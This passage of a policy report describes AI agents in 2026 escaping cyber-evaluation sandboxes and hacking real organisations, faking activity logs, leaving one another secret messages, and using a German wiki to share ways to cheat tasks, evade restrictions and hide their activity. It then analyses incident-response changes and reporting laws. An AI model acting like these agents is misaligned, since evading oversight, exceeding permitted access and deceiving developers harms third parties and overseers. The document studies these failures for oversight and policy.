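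Anthropic deserves credit for the review, because without it the victims might never have learned of the intrusions. It called the review "proactive", which is a little generous for a search that began two days after a competitor's disclosure. Anthropic also had the evidence well before July, in transcripts that existed from the day of each run. In all four runs of the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, and carried on. Anthropic later explained that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. It found the incidents on a Friday and notified the victims on the Monday, though organisations whose credentials were in another company's logs might have preferred to be told on the Saturday.

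A month later, Anthropic changed its explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real so they could keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic called these findings preliminary.

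The July post had already contained most of the facts behind this change, including that a model carried on after recognising a real system, but Anthropic now weighed them differently. It also added a possible earlier cause, training tasks that had rewarded models for cheating. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic had flagged problems in more than 10% of its training environments, and human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed such warnings. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the incidents, but has not shown that they did.

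### Incidents at outside testers

Irregular's error affected other developers too. On July 29, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the case on August 4. A fictional target in the test shared its name with a real website, and a model had broken into the real one. Anthropic's July post describes the same coincidence in one of its incidents, so models from both companies may have entered the same site. Neither company names the site, so a tally of victims from the two posts could count one twice.

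Meta's case followed within days. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an unnamed company from the same Irregular environment, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration. Few other details are available. A single tester's mistake led to intrusions by three developers' models, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of the mistake until Anthropic's review.

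On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, published an *Incident Report* on a cyber evaluation of seven models in 122 runs. Between July 25 and 28, agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than on a technical barrier.

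AISI had deliberately given the agents in its test internet access, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, so no model escaped from the test. A summary of AISI's technical report by the law firm Pinsent Masons lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour.

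AISI told OpenAI on August 3, six days after the discovery and one day before publishing. It had notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. AISI published counts of runs and actions, so readers can judge how common the behaviour was under the test conditions. It acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch evaluations as they ran.

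*Risky Bulletin* extends the second criticism to the whole industry, accusing it of neglecting the tools needed to monitor its models. It also asks whether customers with access to such a model would notice it leaving their networks, given that its developers and a government evaluator took days to notice. Nobody has published an answer, and customers have less experience with such tests than AISI and may keep fewer records.

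### The German wiki

OpenAI did not disclose the next case until journalists had reported it. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), published on September 4, describes more than 15,000 edits by agents to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The agents used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the edits in late August.

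Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents did not need to break in, and this was an intrusion only in a looser sense than the others. But they took over somebody else's site and kept using it while its moderator tried to remove them. If nobody had instructed them to do this, it fits the definition of a control incident that US agencies adopted in October.

Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's officials had known for weeks but kept the matter quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. The officials may have learned of it earlier. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity lasted roughly two months and stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses connected with OpenAI. If the activity began in May, as Reuters reports, those visits would fall around July. The researchers infer that OpenAI's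 employees had found the agents and shut them down. This is plausible, but the visits do not show who in the company understood what had happened.

Before publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not respond to a report it had not seen. The spokesperson added that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in the report on that incident. Four people had told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted efforts to widen the investigation. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation. After publication, OpenAI confirmed the incident in a statement but did not say when it had learned of the activity. The company described the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

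Official definitions of an incident conflicted even on simpler cases, so there was indeed no agreed standard. But OpenAI could have mentioned the wiki without one. It had published a long report on agents' unauthorised message boards nine days before Reuters's article. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer.

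The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. If it arrived before September 4, a regulator knew about the case before the public did. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events, and called for laws that would.

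### Delays from event to publication

The table counts days from the first known event in each case. Where a company gave only the month, the figure is the shortest possible delay.

| Case | First event | Detected | Affected parties told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11 | July 19 (8 days) | July 20 (9 days) | July 21 (10 days) |
| OpenAI: application hosted on Modal | July 9 | During the later investigation | No date published | July 28 (19 days) |
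| Anthropic: three organisations | April | July 24 (85 days or more) | July 27 (88 days or more); one not yet reached | July 30 (91 days or more) |
| AISI: two developers' models | July 25 | July 28 (3 days) | By August 4 | August 4 (10 days) |
| OpenAI: website entered from Irregular's test | No date published | OpenAI heard on July 29 | No date published | August 4 |
| Meta: company entered from Irregular's test | No date published | No date published | No date published | Early August |
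| OpenAI: German wiki | May | Disputed | No date published | September 4 (96 days or more) |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly five days after it began, sooner than any developer or tester in the table. It had reason to hurry because its users needed to replace their access tokens.

The developers and AISI published fairly quickly after detecting an intrusion. OpenAI took two days for the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic took six and AISI took seven. Almost all of the time between intrusion and publication in Anthropic's case, and most of it in OpenAI's, passed before detection. A disclosure deadline that runs from detection would therefore have brought little of this news forward, and it gives a company that seldom reads its logs more time than one that reads them daily. The wiki incident is an exception if Reuters's sources are right, because OpenAI knew about it for weeks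 and a deadline would have made a difference.

### Changes to incident response

OpenAI's changes mostly concern who must act on a warning. It is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its incident plan. The procedure's severity levels determine when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must take part, and who may stop a run or let it restart. OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning now notify security and research staff, with a target of doing so within 30 minutes of flagging something. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

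That rule would probably have changed the outcome of the June 27 alert, if OpenAI had rated the alert serious enough. The responders recognized that the alert was real and identified the activity correctly, but decided it could continue. Under the new rule, they could not have made that choice. OpenAI is also working on software to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.

The company now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It paused some training to strengthen its defences, and on August 26 its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. It also promised clearer rules on how outside partners that run tests should notify it of incidents.

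Anthropic relies more on automatic stops. It built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids a decision like the one OpenAI's on-call staff made in June, but it also ends some harmless runs. Anthropic also paused cyber evaluations of unreleased models while it put the new measures in place.

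Outside partners who test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. Before each evaluation, they should check that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for workarounds. They should state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment, which may be false. They should monitor each run as it happens and end any that breaks the limits.

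AISI is making similar changes. It will require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, add monitoring that can block actions during a run, and search its past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. Irregular paused the affected evaluations and is writing a paper on how to contain such tests.

These measures should make intrusions rarer and detection faster, but they do much less to ensure that affected parties are told. OpenAI's new procedure will establish who coordinates notice to affected parties "where appropriate", but it sets no time limit. Anthropic's practices for partners cover isolation, preparation, scope and monitoring, but set no deadline for informing victims. In September, OpenAI promised to publish within weeks a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment incidents in training, testing and use. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies how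 AI agents behave, had told Reuters in July that government oversight was necessary "because it won't happen otherwise".

### October to December 2026

US agencies responded to the incidents in October. NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance, and the FTC demanded documents. The FTC may learn from those documents when company staff first noticed something wrong, including in the wiki case, for which OpenAI's statement gave no date.

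Anthropic's account also changed again. Its July post attributed the intrusions from Irregular's environment to three models, but Almazora reports that its October stock market filing put the number at four. Anthropic may have found another case in the meantime or counted differently, but investors could not tell which from the two documents.

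## Reporting duties written for frontier models

California already had an AI incident reporting law when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A state official later said the law had not required OpenAI to report the intrusion, so the public learned of it from Hugging Face, journalists and what OpenAI chose to publish. New York and Illinois had adopted California's definition of a reportable incident, and the European Union had written its own.

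### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins training such a model, so its duties can start long before a release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing a framework that describes their safety practices. They must also submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's page for submitting reports.

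An event is a "critical safety incident" if it fits any one of four clauses:

- **Theft or tampering.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and someone dies or is injured.
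- **Deception.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques on its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

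Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research service. The law does not require the developer to tell the victim.

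Members of the public can also file a report, so Hugging Face could have used the same portal. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from anyone else.

Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office and the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. From January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

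The office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that opts to use the substitute violates state law if it does not meet the federal standard, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on that developer. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are unlikely to qualify, because they let each organisation decide which incidents are serious.

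### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion qualified

No deaths or injuries were reported in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the clauses on theft, catastrophe and loss of control don't apply. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but the law counts a loss of control only when someone is hurt.

Only the deception clause could apply, and each of its elements is open to argument.

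| Element of the deception clause | Case that the intrusion met it | Case that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs and left one another secret messages | They may have used every available means to solve a task, without aiming to mislead OpenAI |
| Subverting controls or monitoring | They left a sealed test and took over internal systems | They wanted the answers to a benchmark, and evading controls was a side effect |
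| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The test measured hacking, not deception of OpenAI | OpenAI had switched off safeguards and set the models to exploit software |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company with nobody directing them | No injuries and limited financial harm |

The evidence of deception grew after the first legal analyses. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood Research published their analysis on August 26. The account of the faked logs comes from that analysis, as described by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.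 So the office's conclusion could have been reasonable when Snow gave it but doubtful by the end of the month.

The office later told Mission Local that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover all cyber incidents at AI companies. That is true, but this incident may still have been reportable.

People have read the exception for evaluations in opposite ways. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. One argument for that reading is that OpenAI had asked its models to find and exploit flaws in software, and breaking out through a flaw in an internal service is an example of that skill. Legislators presumably wrote the exception so that a developer could provoke dangerous behaviour without filing a report each time a test succeeded.

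Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. They take "this behavior" to mean the deception, and they describe the benchmark, ExploitGym, as meant to bring out hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment. As far as they knew, nobody had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

The narrower reading fits the text better. If any evaluation qualified for the exemption, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would be redundant, and a developer could keep most of what an unreleased model did outside the law, because such a model spends much of its time in tests. The reporting form's question about internal use suggests that legislators expected some of these cases to be reported.

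Even on that reading, the intrusion had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to satisfy. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the statute's list. OpenAI's own witness at the August 10 hearing, John Lindsay, called the incident a real-world example of AI autonomously conducting attacks from start to finish, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). But the agents stole the answers to a benchmark, which is much less serious than injuring 50 people.

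SB 53 also gives no baseline for "materially increased". Specialists may have learned little from the intrusion about the models' hacking ability, but OpenAI's on-call staff, who saw no need to stop the test in late June, learned a great deal. A cautious developer would have filed a report on these facts, but a reluctant one could have defended not filing one.

Officials responsible for the law sometimes leave out its deception clause when they describe it. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, mentions only incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, so legislators who relied on it would have had no reason to ask about deception.

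A report would have added little to what the public already knew. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, when it linked its models to the break-in, its deadline was August 4, two weeks after it published its first account. The four-part form does not require developers to say how they detected the incident or whether there had been earlier warnings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that OpenAI's promised post-mortem would probably be more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

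Even a low harm threshold would not have covered all of Anthropic's case. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that one of the models in its three incidents was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but doesn't require it. Bauer-Kahan said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying now. Because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use for training, outsiders often cannot check which models the law covers.

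Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion. That bill would have treated a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of controls, as a reportable incident even if no one was injured. But the event would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

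### Proposals to change SB 53

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a legal duty to disclose attacks by agents. On August 21, OpenAI published a request for a stronger version of California's SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* calls it the first request of its kind from a major AI laboratory. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

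OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It would define a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This improves on SB 53 because the word "could" means a near miss would count. The definition covers the attack on Hugging Face and probably Anthropic's most serious case, in which a model reached a company's production data.

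OpenAI's definition also has large gaps. It would omit the German wiki case, because the agents took over a site that anyone could edit and so bypassed no security controls and compromised no confidential information. It would also omit the July 4 and 5 takeover of OpenAI's own internal service, because no third party was involved. That takeover was one of the best warnings of what followed. A regulator trying to prevent the next intrusion would want to hear about such failures before they affect third parties.

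Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. The Next Web also reports a Business Insider journalist's less charitable view that OpenAI gets to advertise how capable its unreleased models are and then take credit for restraining them. Both views can be true, and neither affects whether the proposed wording would work.

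Governor Newsom ordered California agencies in September to develop new AI safety plans, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would expand incident reporting, let the state set baseline standards, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) contrasts this with the voluntary approach in Washington. The recommendations have no legal force until the Legislature acts on them.

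Two days earlier, Attorney General Rob Bonta had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the company told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of them all. Bonta wants a court to impose penalties and order changes in OpenAI's practices (Lecher, 2026, *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*). If the figure of more than 80 is right, the state learned through an investigation about dozens of events that SB 53's reporting system had not been designed to collect.

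On December 7, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, the ASSURE Act. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. It would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents and would allow a state agency to shut down models in an emergency.

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the lower casualty figure alone would not have made it reportable as a harm. The figure would have mattered for the deception clause, because agents that roam the internet stealing credentials could plausibly enter a hospital's systems and injure a patient, which is much easier to show than a risk to 50 people. The separate duty to disclose losses of control matters more, because a developer would not have to judge whether its agents had been deceptive.

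AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations and place outside evaluators inside the companies. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that endorses the bill, describes it as SB 53 with real enforcement. Senate Bill 27, which Josh Becker introduced on the same day, would go further by limiting how much computing power developers can devote to AI research. Bonta's department is co-sponsoring both bills, and Wiener supports amending his law. The bills can move forward when the Legislature returns in January.

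### New York, Illinois and the European Union

According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the same doubts about deception, evaluations and catastrophic risk apply to both. A developer that decided it had nothing to report in California could give the same reasons in New York and Illinois.

New York's law is stricter once an incident qualifies. Starting January 1, 2027, a large developer must report an incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The shorter deadline may achieve little if the developer takes weeks to make that determination. The state is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to handle the reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

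The EU AI Act starts from a different definition. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, a tenth of California's current threshold. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

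- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to require a report, and so is serious property damage well below $1 billion. But a break-in that exposes data without causing any of these harms may not require one.

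The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of that gap for companies that sign it. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining harms. The breach category includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

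OpenAI signed the code, so if the Hugging Face intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach, the company had until July 25 to report it, ten days before California's deadline on its most natural reading. The code also calls for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which would have given regulators far more information than California's short statement. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so only the Act's general duty to report without undue delay could apply to its incident.

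Whether EU law covers models in internal testing is less certain. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. But the Commission's guidelines suggest that these models are covered, because they treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. OpenAI used both a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a prototype that it never meant to release. It would have struggled to argue that the released model was exempt, though it might have argued that a test with the safeguards off was a separate development activity.

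These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2, 2026, three weeks after the intrusion. A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

The Commission's one known statement on the 2026 incidents came on September 7, when it confirmed that OpenAI had reported the German wiki case. OpenAI may have thought EU law required the report, or it may have filed it as a precaution. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements, so American officials could eventually learn of such cases through Brussels.

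### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

Developers have no comparable federal duty. On September 29, 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor who reads a company's logs might find an incident the company missed, but a commitment to hire auditors does not give victims or the public a right to hear about it.

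Members of Congress have made three main proposals on frontier models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That requirement would not have prevented the July intrusion, which happened during testing.

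The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closer to addressing the problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could learn of an incident without waiting for a report. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, a term that fits Hugging Face well. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and none of the three proposals is law.

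### Where to set the threshold

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophe in specified circumstances; deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Same definition as California | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cyber breaches |
| First deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
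| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
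| Models in internal testing | Yes, with a disputed exception for evaluations | Same exception as California | Disputed before release |

Supporters of a low threshold want governments to hear about failures before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials would learn little from reports required only after mass casualties or enormous damage, because the news would already have covered those events. They also object that a developer often cannot know whether an event shows deception or increased risk until someone has investigated it, and the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They would require a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a failure of safety or security.

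One argument for a high reporting threshold is that an emergency office notified every time an agent misbehaves in a test may overlook the notice that matters. The number of notices would depend heavily on what triggers a report. Anthropic found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions against outsiders in ten of 122. If developers had to report every attempt to break a test's limits, including attempts their software blocked, the number could be much larger.

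OpenAI's 80 reported losses of control suggest that a moderate threshold would be manageable. Even if all of them happened within one year, that would be about three every two weeks. An office could read that many short reports, although it would need technical staff to judge them. Arnold and Llerena suggest brief initial notices, fuller reports after the emergency, and periodic or aggregated reporting for less urgent events. They would also let an agency adjust the categories by regulation, so that companies could stop reporting a kind of failure once officials understood it.

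Getting developers to report candidly is a harder problem. A duty to report makes a developer that searches its logs carefully look worse than one that does not. Developers also have a legal reason to hold back, because the 80 losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged to the attorney general's office now appear in a lawsuit against OpenAI. SB 53 keeps reports out of public records, but its reporting section does not bar the state from using them against the company. A narrow definition of a reportable incident lets staff record and discuss a near miss without creating evidence for a regulator.

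Arnold and Llerena observe that under the present voluntary system, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet. Mandatory reporting would remove some of that disadvantage if the law also required a minimum standard of monitoring. Without that standard, a developer could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Legislators could protect candour more directly by barring penalties for the contents of a prompt and honest report, while still penalising companies that conceal an incident.

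A low reporting threshold would work best if it depended on facts that staff can establish within hours, such as whether an agent got past the limits of its test or touched a system outside it. If such a rule had applied to OpenAI's alert of June 27, with a 72-hour deadline, the company would have had to report to the state by June 30, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, when the agents were already inside. Earlier notice would have helped only if someone at the office had understood it and had the power to make OpenAI stop the test. California's legislators are only now considering that power.

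## Reporting duties under general cybersecurity and data law

Most companies that sell or use AI agents don't train frontier models, so SB 53 and similar laws don't apply to them. They may still have to report a failure under general laws on product security, personal data or securities. Their duties under these laws depend on whether an attacker exploited the product, whose data leaked, and what business the company is in, regardless of which model the agent uses.

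### What vendors must report under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since September 11, 2026. The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under its own name, so a vendor that builds its agent on another company's model must make these reports for the agent.

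A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in someone's system without permission. Good-faith research doesn't count, so the vendors would not have had to report the three coding-agent hijacks that Aonan Guan demonstrated, even though each exposed credentials. According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a guide by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has added that a published exploit doesn't count either unless an attack has been observed.

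An incident is severe if it damages or could damage the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could let malicious code run in the product or on a user's network. The Act's introductory recitals describe severe incidents more narrowly, as attacks on the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance. Their example is an attacker inserting malicious code into the security update channel, which closely resembles the LiteLLM backdoor of March 2026.

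| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Countries where the product is available; for an incident, whether the cause may be malicious |
| Fuller notice | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Nature of the flaw or incident, and what the vendor and users can do about it |
| Final report | Exploited vulnerability: 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available. Severe incident: one month after the fuller notice | Severity, impact, cause or attacker where known, and remedies |

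The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. Removing a permission or a tool from the agent would count as a mitigation and start the 14 days, even if the vendor tried to put off the report indefinitely by arguing that prompt injection can never be fully fixed.

The 24 hours start when the manufacturer, after an initial assessment, is reasonably certain that attackers are exploiting its product or that an incident has compromised it. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft that the Commission finalised in July, calls for that assessment to begin immediately, including when the tip comes from a customer or the press. The guidance is not binding, and a vendor that investigates slowly still has longer before it must report.

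A vendor files each report once, on a platform that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has run since September 11. The report goes to ENISA and to one national response team, which passes it on to other countries where the product is available. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a vendor with no main establishment in the EU should choose the team in the country where its authorised representative is based. If it has none, it should choose by the location of its importer, then its distributor, and finally by where it has the most users.

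The most useful duty for buyers is that manufacturers must also inform affected users, and all users where appropriate, including about steps they can take themselves. If a manufacturer fails to do so in time, the national team may inform them instead. Users who had pinned a vulnerable version of a coding agent, as some did after Guan's report, would have a right to a warning, though not necessarily a public one, once attackers began using the flaw.

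The Act also provides that reporting an event does not by itself increase the reporter's liability, which gives vendors one less reason to stay silent, although they remain liable for the failure. *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the software company noze, puts the maximum fine for breaching the Act's essential requirements at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The provisions on fines are not among those that apply early, so a vendor that misses a reporting deadline before December 2027 seems to risk little under the Act itself.

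### Hosted agents and open-source tools

The Act covers software that users install, but generally not software they only access over the internet. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the final guidance, phone apps and browser extensions are covered, but web applications used only through a browser usually aren't. A coding agent that runs on a developer's laptop is therefore covered, while a hosted one like Amazon's Kiro Web probably isn't, even if both are vulnerable to the same hidden instruction.

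The Act can cover a vendor's servers when part of its agent is installed. The servers count as part of the product if the vendor developed the software on them and the product needs that software to perform one of its functions. Another company's online service doesn't count. The Commission's draft treats such a service like a component, giving the example of a bank's app that relies on an outside firm's support chat.

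By analogy, a model that an agent vendor rents from its developer is also a component. The vendor has to report if attackers exploit a flaw in its own product, but a developer that offers the model only as an online service probably does not have to report under this Act. A weakness in one popular model could therefore lead dozens of agent vendors to file reports, while the developer, which is best placed to explain the weakness, files none.

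Open-source tools are exempt if nobody makes money from them. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that free software can fall under the Act when its maker uses it to earn money from other services. A company that gives away a coding agent to sell access to the model behind it is therefore probably not exempt. People who only contribute code don't have to report. Foundations and companies that support free software intended for commercial use have lighter duties, which begin in December 2027, and they face no fines. ENISA's platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports, so a volunteer whose agent tool is attacked would have to contact a national team directly.

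### Other European and American duties

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours |
| GDPR (EU) | The organisation that decides how and why to use personal data | Loss, alteration or exposure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |
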